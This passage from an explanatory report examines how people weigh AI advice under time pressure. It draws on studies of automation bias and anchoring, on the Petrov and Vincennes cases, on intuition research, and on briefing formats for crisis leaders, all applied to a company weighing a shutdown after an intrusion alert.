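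Cohen-Hatton and Honey did not measure whether the commanders made better decisions. Some of the effect may also be a change in what commanders said aloud, because the training had them practise explaining their choices using the three questions. The test came within an hour or so of the training, so the experiments don't show how long the habit would last. The case for the questions is that they take almost no time and let people who may know something the leader does not hear the leader's reasoning.

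British fire services have since adopted a similar approach. The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) includes "decision controls", a rapid mental check, in its guidance for incident commanders. NFCC's *Decision-making*, which covers emergency control rooms, states that people often move straight from assessment to action and includes safeguards for when they do.

At the distribution company, the head of warehousing could answer the three questions in a minute. She wants to stop the intruder before encryption starts. She expects a shutdown to take an hour and halt deliveries until at least the morning. For the third question, she has to go back to the analyst, because she cannot weigh the benefits against the risks without knowing that the chance of a real intrusion is 47% rather than 8%.

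### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they mostly agreed. They argued that intuition is recognition, and that people can only recognise patterns they have had a chance to learn. Intuition can therefore be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to be a good guide to what happens next, and the person has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback.

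A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players cannot know the next card, but the odds are stable and a good player learns them. Kahneman and Klein thought that firefighters and experienced nurses often have both a regular environment and the chance to learn its patterns, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, because people can feel just as sure without that basis.

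Fire commanders get very good feedback. One commander Klein interviewed expected the smoke to turn white within about 30 to 60 seconds if his crew's water was reaching the centre of the fire. When the smoke stayed dark, he knew the real fire was somewhere else. Over 23 years, a commander can make thousands of small predictions like this and see how nearly all of them turn out.

An executive deciding whether to shut down a company gets almost none of this practice. Someone who runs a business for six years might face one or two crises of that size, and those crises may have little in common. An intruder can also change tactics to avoid the defenses that worked last time, so past intrusions are a worse guide than past fires.

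The feedback is also poor, because if the company shuts down and no encryption follows, the shutdown may have stopped an intruder or there may have been nobody to stop. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could detect typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before any symptoms appeared. His predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. An operating officer who orders a shutdown at every alert could similarly go years without a successful attack and feel more certain each time.

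Executives' intuition can still be useful in a crisis. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals often have real skill in some parts of their job and none in others, and cannot easily tell which is which. The head of warehousing probably knows very well how long staff take to switch to paper and which pharmacies run short first, because she deals with late deliveries every week. The analyst sees hundreds of alerts and, for most of them, finds out fairly soon whether they were real. Neither has had much chance to learn to predict when an intruder will strike. On that question, the company would do better to rely on estimates and thresholds it worked out beforehand than on whoever sounds most certain.

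Kahneman and Klein thought that simple statistical rules beat experts most clearly where the cues are weak, because a rule uses those cues more consistently than a person does. But building a rule takes many past cases, and for rare crises there may be too few. A person may also notice an unusual fact that makes the rule irrelevant, although people think they see such exceptions more often than they occur.

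### Stanislav Petrov and the USS Vincennes

Two military cases from the 1980s often appear in arguments about whether to trust people or machines. In both, an officer had minutes to interpret information from a computer, though neither case involved machine learning.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained to David Hoffman of The Washington Post, in *"I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut"* (1999), that he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but missiles would have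 taken several more minutes to come into its view, so this was weak evidence. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used for both civil and military flights. The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings and got no reply, and a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people, all of whom died.

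The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's computer system, Aegis, had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw, a process the report called "scenario fulfillment". In Klein's terms, they recognised the wrong pattern and did not act on the signs that didn't fit it.

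These cases do not give a simple rule for whether people should overrule machines or machines should overrule people. Aegis had the right altitude, but the large screens in the Vincennes' control room did not display it, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on small readouts to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. This was partly a design failure. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and correctly judged that it was not a threat.

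Petrov's reasoning was good, but it could have been wrong. A small first strike against Soviet command centres was conceivable, and he later admitted he had not been sure. The low base rate supported his judgment, since nobody had ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. It is uncertain whether he prevented a war, although many accounts claim he did. His job was to report the warning, and the officers above him might have doubted it too.

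The two officers also faced different consequences if they were wrong. Petrov could call the alarm false and keep watching. If radar had then picked up missiles, he could have corrected himself, though he would have lost several minutes. Rogers could not undo a missile strike, but he also had reason to fear waiting. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had not fired on it, and killed 37 sailors.

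A person who refused to believe any warning of an attack would have been right in both cases, and on almost every other day of the Cold War, but would have missed a real attack. We cannot tell from two false alarms how often an officer, or a computer, would recognise a real one. People also remember these cases because of how they ended, and there is no comparable record of the many occasions when an operator correctly believed a machine or wrongly dismissed it. A fair comparison needs many warnings, both real and false, and a record of what the person and the machine would each have decided alone. Experiments with AI advice can provide this, because the researchers choose when the machine is wrong.

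## How time pressure changes the use of AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice under time limits involve small decisions, such as whether two photographs show the same face. These experiments are still the most direct evidence of how time pressure affects people's use of the advice.

### Anchoring and automation bias

A person with automation bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Anchoring is a wider tendency, with or without a machine, to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky described it in 1974, when they showed that even an irrelevant number could pull people's later estimates towards it. People give a machine's estimate too much weight when they anchor on it, and too little when they anchor on their own first guess.

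Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the distribution company's analyst thinks an intruder will start encrypting files in 200 minutes. The monitoring system estimates 100 minutes, and the analyst settles on 140. The weight of advice is (140 − 200) ÷ (100 − 200), or 0.6, because the analyst moved 60% of the way towards the system's figure. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means the analyst adopted it completely.

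The weight is negative if a person moves away from the advice, and above 1 if they overshoot it. Some researchers therefore use a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the shift by the sum of the shift and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. For the analyst this is 60 ÷ (60 + 40), again 0.6. But if the analyst distrusted the system and moved away from the advice, from 200 to 220, the ordinary weight would be −0.2, while the normalised one would be 20 ÷ (20 + 120), or 0.14, which looks like slight reliance.

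Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research suggesting that people should generally move about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice but typically move only about 30% of the way. In one study of general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk, the average weight on the advice was 0.54. Researchers need to know how good the advice was before they can treat a high weight as a sign of overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

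### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The estimate matters because one common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably. The participants first worked without AI. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an estimate from a real AI system on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second limit on each of half the images.

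The AI reduced the average error in participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the system was very accurate on only about half the images, and in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), participants followed it from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side. In another 29, correct advice led participants to switch from the wrong side to the correct one.

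Harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without a time limit, occurring in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. Participants did rely more on the AI overall under time pressure, with their average normalised weight rising from 0.48 to 0.54. The errors in harmful reversals were also larger, averaging 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more common. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because errors varied so much from case to case that chance could easily produce a gap of this size between two groups of 19.

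The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among the cases where bad advice could have overturned a good judgement. But people who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes disagree with themselves. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

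Participants relied on the AI less if they had more experience, and more if they felt more confident while using it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same 560 assessments, reports that average confidence was almost the same without a time limit (3.65 out of 5) as with one (3.63). A supervisor who asks a hurried expert "are you sure?" would therefore probably not learn that the expert had relied more on the AI.

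### Seeing the advice before or after deciding

In an earlier study, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters when people see AI advice. Members of the public worked through logic puzzles in which they used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. Some had no help. Others saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation, either alongside the puzzle or only after they had given a first answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

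In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. With the countdown, overreliance on advice shown at the start rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with a countdown kept nearly the same pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people each work for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none.

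| | Accuracy, no time pressure | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Accuracy, time pressure | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice before deciding | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Accuracy scores give half a mark for choosing the weaker medicine, and overreliance is the share of faulty (wrong or second-best) recommendations that participants adopted. Without timers, whether participants saw the advice before or after answering made no clear difference to any measure. With timers, participants who saw the advice first adopted 59% of the faulty recommendations, while those who had to answer first adopted 44%.

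The extra overreliance had surprisingly little effect on accuracy, which averaged 74% with advice first and 76% with advice second, a difference that could be due to chance. Following the AI helps on the puzzles it gets right, and timed participants who saw its advice first also saved 14 seconds per puzzle. At these speeds, a person who sees the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points for a person who answers first.

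Showing the software's opinion at once makes sense for an analyst with a long queue of minor alerts, who can then get to the next one sooner. Speed is a weak reason to do the same for the operating officer, who has only one shutdown to decide on.

### Ten minutes or thirty with a language model

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task much closer to an executive's than choosing a medicine for an alien, which takes about a minute. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in return for dropping lawsuits. They had seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical involved. Each participant wrote an essay justifying a decision.

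Half of the participants had 10 minutes and half had 30. Within each half, some could question a chatbot about the documents throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for mistakes such as invented facts. Afterwards, participants had to recall the main idea of each document, for up to seven points.

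| Access to the chatbot | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it only near the end. With 30 minutes, those who started without it did better. The differences between individual groups at 30 minutes are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall reversal is too large for that.

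Extra time helped people who started without the chatbot because they spent it thinking of more arguments. With 30 minutes instead of 10, they each added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them. People who had the chatbot from the start added almost none, even those who lost access to it after 10 minutes and had another 20 to work. They seem to have anchored on the chatbot's answers early in the task. They also remembered less of the documents, which would matter to an executive who later has to answer questions about the decision.

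When there was plenty of time, participants who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as people with no chatbot, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had written only arguments against the company's offer, then used the chatbot to add about two in favour. When time was short, late access was nearly useless. Participants had the chatbot for only the last three minutes or so, and 38% of them said they could not use it effectively.

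The task has no correct answer, so the scores measure how well people argued. Zhi and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models now available. A stronger model might have raised the essay scores of people who used it early, but it probably would not have helped them remember documents they had not read closely.

### Why the experiments disagree

Other researchers have found that time pressure increases reliance on automation, reduces it, or does either depending on the task. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by the same group for the same conclusion about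 dependence.

They cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey for the opposite conclusion. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the aid's advice came first, the shorter time made participants less accurate whether or not they had the aid. When the advice came after they had inspected the X-ray, the shorter time made only those without the aid less accurate.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion. Cutting the time for a first answer had different effects on a spatial puzzle and a counting task. But people followed the AI more when they had longer to weigh its suggestion, so haste does not always lead to deference.

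These findings conflict less if time pressure keeps people close to whichever judgement came first. In Cao's experiment, participants had already committed to an answer, and abandoning one takes time, so those with less time moved less towards the AI's answer. In Swaroop's experiment, people who saw the recommendation at the start began from the AI's answer and stayed closer to it when they had less time. The pathologists also saw the AI's estimate from the start of the second round, and they too relied on it more when hurried.

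A short look at the evidence can also increase reliance on AI advice by weakening a person's first judgement. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed pairs of faces to 129 people for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer with no time limit. They changed their minds on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for 10.

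The published averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. People in the fast condition therefore had more mistakes to correct, which alone could account for most of the extra switching, so they did not necessarily trust the system more. They also switched far more often when they had been guessing. When the system was wrong, participants changed their answer on 33% of the pairs where they had guessed, but on only 7% of those where they had felt certain.

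Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in accepted system errors under time pressure, but this is weak evidence that there was no effect, because the system made only two errors in each condition. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy dropped between their first and final answers by 44% in the two-second condition and by 31% in the ten-second condition, which suggests that wrong advice may do more harm under time pressure.

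Task difficulty also seems to matter, since people have little reason to rely on an aid when they can quickly see the answer themselves. Hua and colleagues had first tried an easier set of faces and found the same pattern, but it was too weak to be statistically significant. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), a follow-up to the drone experiments, found that complying with a reliable aid under time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

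Anchoring does not easily explain the luggage experiments. If people in a hurry stay close to advice they have seen first, a highly reliable aid should have protected Rieger and Manzey's participants from the effects of the shorter time limit, but it did not. In another experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% under high time pressure, and participants did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). Perhaps reading the advice took time they needed to examine the X-ray. Anchoring probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies, but it cannot explain all of it, and nobody has yet varied the order of advice, the difficulty and the two time limits in a single experiment.

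### What the remedies cost

The remedy for overreliance with the most evidence is asking people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. In Swaroop's second experiment, this reduced overreliance under time pressure from 59% to 44% but added 14 seconds per puzzle, about a third more time. Without timers, the difference in time was only three seconds.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who had no time limit. Each looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's opinion straight away, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. This extra step did not measurably increase the time taken. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely changed their diagnosis, and they were less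 likely than the other group to ask for a colleague's opinion.

People who judge first can anchor on their own judgment instead of the AI's. In one study, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who ignored it rejected some correct advice along with the incorrect. Seeing the advice early still helped only slightly, because radiologists who did so also copied the AI's mistakes. Whether a company should make people judge first therefore depends on whether the person or the AI is right more often. Judging first makes the most sense when the person has evidence the software lacks, and the least when the person would only be guessing.

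Another approach is to give people longer on doubtful cases. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants predicted students' performance with AI help. Those with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's recommendation. The delay this adds depends on how many cases get the extra time. If an analyst has 20 alerts to check at two minutes each, doubling the time for all of them adds 40 minutes, while doubling it for the four most doubtful adds eight.

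Choosing those four is difficult. If the company relies on the software's confidence score, an alert on which the software is confidently wrong will get no extra attention. Checking whether the analyst's first answer differs from the software's would be a useful second test, though the analyst would have to judge before seeing the software's answer. Cao's result also suggests that the best use of extra time may depend on which came first. If the analyst has already committed to an answer, more time to consider the advice may mostly increase the advice's influence. An analyst who has seen the software's opinion first probably needs the time to look at the evidence again.

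Swaroop and colleagues also explored adapting the format to the person. They divided participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less, and looked at a group who saw a random mixture of formats under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the people who overrelied more scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Those who overrelied less did about equally well either way, and were faster when the advice came first. Across the whole group and both easy and hard puzzles, answering first took an average of 66 seconds instead of 43. An adaptive system would add a delay of roughly 23 seconds only when people who overrely face hard cases.

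This idea is promising but untested. The researchers analysed data they had already collected and did not build a system that adapts. They could predict from the first half of a session who would rely too much on the AI in the second half, but personality questionnaires were little help. A company would therefore have to watch how each person responds to advice that later turns out to be wrong. It could do that for an analyst who handles hundreds of alerts, especially if it planted test cases, but not for an executive who faces a crisis every few years.

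### From single judgements to an executive team

All these experiments tested people working alone. Except in the essay task, participants had between two seconds and a few minutes for each judgement and repeated the task many times, so they could learn how much the AI helped. The resulting percentages, such as 7% or 59%, depend heavily on how often each AI was wrong and how hard each task was, so they are not a sound basis for predicting what a board will do.

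The finding that people relied on the AI most when they had been guessing is more likely to apply to executives, because the head of warehousing is close to guessing when an analyst telephones her about an intrusion. Experience made the pathologists less reliant on AI, but her experience is in warehousing rather than intrusions. High stakes may offer some protection, since the veterinary radiologists hardly anchored on the AI for critical or life-threatening findings. However, they were experts looking directly at the X-ray, and an executive usually sees only someone else's summary.

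Executives also cannot judge first in the way the experiments required, because the alert is the reason for the call. By the time the head of warehousing hears about the intrusion, she knows the software has raised an alarm. The analyst she is talking to was the first to see the software's assessment, so the analyst's view is not independent of it. In a company where fewer than one alert in ten is real, however, alarm fatigue may lead her to dismiss both the alert and the analyst's view.

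A team could protect her from some of this, because several people are less likely to share the same gap in knowledge, but it could also make things worse. The attentional focus model, a theory of how groups behave under time pressure, predicts that they concentrate on a few obvious facts and rush to agree. If the first person to speak repeats the software's estimate, the others may anchor on it, and the chief executive will hear five people agree when only one of them has thought about the question.

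Before anyone reads out the software's estimate, the company could ask each person on the call to write down how likely a real intrusion is and how long the business could manage without the order system. That might take two of the 15 minutes the company had to spare in its original timeline. Since these people know different parts of the business, the group could use a wide spread in their answers to decide what to discuss next. No experiment described here has tried this with executives. If the company had only ten minutes left, the essay results suggest it should show them the AI's summary straight away.

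## What a leader should be told about an AI alert

The analyst knows far more about the intrusion than the head of warehousing can take in during a few minutes on the phone, so someone has to choose what to tell her first. Few researchers have studied how senior people use AI evidence in decisions like hers. One of the closest studies took place inside the British government.

### Sixteen officials and an election threat

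Hughes, Carter and colleagues studied how intelligence analysts should present findings that come partly or wholly from AI in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024). They did the study for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned it together with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government. Over seven months the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise, in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies talked through an invented crisis.

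The exercise concerned election security, and the researchers wanted to know what would make the officials confident enough to act. The officials read assessments that drew on the output of a machine-learning system for classifying material. The researchers had invented the system and its output, but such a system was technically plausible.

The officials questioned the AI evidence much harder than they would normally question other intelligence. All of them were uneasy about models whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted support from sources a person could follow. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to establish its cause. They thought an AI finding could start an investigation and show where to look next, but could not justify high-stakes action on its own.

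Distinguishing events from causes is useful at the distribution company. Its monitoring system can show that a purchasing account logged in overnight and copied files, but it provides much weaker evidence about why. A criminal may be preparing to encrypt the network, or a buyer may be working late before a stocktake.

Technical knowledge varied widely among the 16 officials. Those who had it led the discussion, which shut the others out of parts of it. One participant "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". In a company this could lead to a worse decision, because the people who understand the software rarely know what a shutdown would do to deliveries. If the head of warehousing goes quiet when the discussion turns to classifiers, the group loses its best source on that question.

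The study is small and gives few figures for how many people held each view. Hughes and colleagues describe no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source, so some of the caution may have come from the scenario rather than the AI. They also acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. Officials who ask for more corroboration in a seminar might ask for less during a real disruption at night.

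Hughes and colleagues expected officials to want less reassurance as AI became familiar, and they recommended training to build trust. But more trust in a system is an improvement only if its alerts have proved reliable. If one alert in 12 is real, an executive has good reason to ask for a second source, however familiar the software becomes.

### A short summary with the detail behind it

Because the people being briefed differ in technical knowledge, Hughes and colleagues proposed a layered briefing. Everyone would receive an assessment that a non-technical reader can understand. Anyone could ask for an annex on how the system has performed and where it tends to fail. Before an especially important meeting, decision-makers could also attend a short expert briefing on the system's limits. The officials in the exercise thought it essential to have a technical expert in the room as well.

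Analysts would prepare the top layer by reducing the technical detail in steps. They start with measures such as error rates and with the origin of the training data, and condense these into judgements of the model's accuracy and past consistency. From those they produce a single rating of statistical confidence, which helps them word the final assessment. The analysts remain responsible for the result. Most interviewees thought the finished document would usually need only a note that AI had played a part.

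This reduction can remove the figure a leader needs most. The distribution company's system classifies 95% of episodes correctly, mainly because it ignores 3,781 of the 3,980 harmless ones. A system that never raised an alert would classify 99.5% correctly. A leader who hears "95% accurate" may well conclude that an alert is 95% likely to be real, when the true figure is 8.3%. The top layer should therefore give the probability that this particular alert is real, and overall accuracy should go in the annex.

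A layered briefing does not stop technical staff from dominating the meeting, since they will be the ones who read the annex. The chair could ask operational managers for their views before taking questions about the model. An expert briefing also takes time that a company under attack may not have, so executives need a basic explanation of the monitoring system months before an alert.

### Changes in official guidance since the study

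In their first recommendation, Hughes and colleagues asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British intelligence analysts, to agree standard terms for the limitations of AI evidence and to set a threshold for when to tell decision-makers that analysts had used AI. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to consider the study's findings carefully when it came out in April 2024, according to the UK Government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*.

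PHIA published two relevant documents in March 2025, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (PHIA, 2025) and a set of common standards (PHIA, 2025). Neither mentions AI, but the standards apply to all assessments, whatever their source. They require analysts to distinguish judgements that rest on information from those that rest only on assumptions, identify critical gaps, and explain any change from an earlier assessment. Where appropriate, analysts should also name the evidence that would make them more or less certain. PHIA may have issued unpublished advice on AI within government.

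Other parts of government have done more, though mostly for people who produce analysis rather than those who read it. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* gives civil service analysts guidance and examples, and stresses human oversight. The Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* lists approved advice from across government, including a late-2025 ethics framework for data and AI.

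### Briefing formats that crisis teams already use

British emergency services send their first report from an incident in a fixed order. JESIP's *M/ETHANE*, from a programme that helps police, fire and ambulance services work together, sets out the headings:

- **M**ajor incident: whether the service has declared one
- **E**xact location
- **T**ype of incident
- **H**azards, both present and possible
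- **A**ccess, meaning the safe routes in and out
- **N**umber of casualties, with the severity of injuries if possible
- **E**mergency services on the scene or needed.

For smaller incidents, crews leave out the M but keep checking whether the event has become a major one. A fixed order makes gaps easy to notice, so a control room that has heard nothing about hazards knows to ask. JESIP expects wider use of the format to make responses faster and more accurate, but gives no measurements.

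METHANE has no heading for the probability that the incident is real, and does not need one, because a firefighter at a collapsed building can see that it has collapsed. After an AI alert, the main uncertainty may be whether anything has happened at all, so a company that copies the format has to add that heading.

After the first report, commanders from the different services use the Joint Decision Model, described in JESIP's *Joint Doctrine* (2024). They gather information, assess the risks and form a working strategy, consider their legal powers and policies, identify options, then act, review the result and start again. Throughout, they try to answer three questions: what is happening, so what, and what might happen next. Before acting, they run a separate set of checks, which begins with three questions almost the same as those Cohen-Hatton and Honey taught fire commanders.

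The doctrine also contains five tests for information: relevance, accuracy, currency, the reliability of its source, and whether other information supports or contradicts it. The last two are easy to confuse when the source is a machine. The monitoring system's past record is evidence of its reliability, but only a separate check can show whether other information supports the current alert.

At national level, ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). *The Amber Book* (Cabinet Office, 2025), the government's crisis manual, describes the shared summary that staff prepare for them, called the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. It covers facts and figures, the main developments and decisions, trends, and upcoming decisions. Staff show it on screens and go through it at the start of key meetings. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, it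 is meant to keep departments and delivery bodies working on the same basis.

Simon Baugh, a former head of the government's communication service, warns that the first version is often murky (Baugh, in *What happens in COBR*). A mistake in a shared picture can also mislead everyone in the room. The staff who compile it are therefore also responsible for challenging departments whose reports do not fit what planners expected.

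The distribution company could use the contents of this summary, but it would need a faster timetable, because an intruder could encrypt all the company's files within seven hours. In the manual's example of a normal crisis day, departments send in their information an hour after the first staff meeting, officials meet two hours later, and ministers meet in the seventh hour, after an updated summary.

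Armed forces work out what to tell a commander by starting from the decisions the commander will have to make. Joint Staff J7's *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), from the US military's joint training staff, describes lists of what a commander must know to make particular decisions. Planners draw up these lists before an operation begins. One chart has the form "if these conditions hold, consider this action", and marks each condition as achieved, partially achieved, not achieved or not assessed. The last label is valuable because "no sign that the intruder reached the backups" could otherwise mean either that somebody looked and found nothing or that nobody has looked.

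The paper keeps these lists separate from "wake-up criteria", the events that staff must report to a commander at once even if they require no decision. It also advises headquarters to specify who must be notified, how soon, and whether by phone or email.

Lists made in advance cover only decisions that somebody foresaw, and J7 warns that senior commanders cannot predict all of theirs. Staffs also struggle to use the lists well. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* reports that across several large exercises, staffs often failed to give commanders the information they needed.

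| Format | Where the company could use it | Main weakness for an AI alert |
|---|---|---|
| METHANE report | The analyst's first call | No heading for the chance of a false alarm |
| Joint Decision Model | Discussion between the people deciding | No method for comparing costs |
| Shared crisis picture | The summary everyone on the call sees | Staff need hours to compile it |
| Critical information requirements | Planning before any alert | Misses decisions that nobody foresaw |

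### How ministers saw the Covid-19 data

The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic has published unusually detailed evidence about how information reached a head of government. According to openDemocracy, a British news site, the inquiry heard about spreadsheets, phone calls and people copying figures from scraps of paper onto whiteboards in the early weeks of the pandemic. Senior figures in Downing Street complained about "random" graphs put in front of Boris Johnson, then prime minister, and worried that he would be "winging it" without better briefings.

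Better graphs might not have been enough. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence to the inquiry that Johnson struggled with key terms, statistics and charts. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said advisers elsewhere in Europe had similar complaints about their own leaders. A briefing that only a statistician can follow will probably fail with many capable politicians and executives.

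Downing Street gained its own data science team in the summer of 2020, according to an official statement (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). Another statement, from a senior member of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), mentions a daily data dashboard for the prime minister. It also describes a reorganisation that separated two jobs more clearly, with one group assessing and presenting the evidence and another advising ministers on how to respond.

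Separating those jobs makes sense because a person who already favours a shutdown may pick the most alarming graph without meaning to. At the distribution company, one tired analyst may have to do both at night. The analyst can still describe the evidence first and then make a recommendation, so the head of warehousing can accept one and question the other.

These are the recollections of people involved in the response, some of whom had reputations to protect. They cannot show that the dashboard improved decisions, because the government also had much more data by then. The UK Government's *Chapter 4*, part of an official technical report on the pandemic, notes that methods for collecting and assessing data changed as the pandemic went on. Readers of a daily dashboard also have months to get used to its layout, whereas an executive facing an intrusion has one night, so she needs to have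 seen the format beforehand.

In its reply to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) agreed that people with authority and technical expertise need accurate data, technical advice and a range of options. The options are easy to overlook. A dashboard can show a worsening outbreak very clearly without showing what anyone could do about it.

### Saying how likely and how sure

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior people responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a reader at the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (*Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

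British analysts now use a fixed vocabulary, which PHIA calls the Probability Yardstick.

| Approximate probability | Term |
|---|---|
| Above 0 to 5% | Remote chance |
| 10 to 20% | Highly unlikely |
| 25 to 35% | Unlikely |
| 40% to just under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| 55 to 75% | Likely or probable |
| 80 to 90% | Highly likely |
| 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain |

PHIA prefers these terms to exact figures because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. A company that has counted its alerts has that data and can give the number. At 8.3%, an unchecked alert falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely". Executives given only one of those phrases could wrongly conclude that they needn't act, when 8.3% is above the company's 5% threshold for its cheaper precaution.

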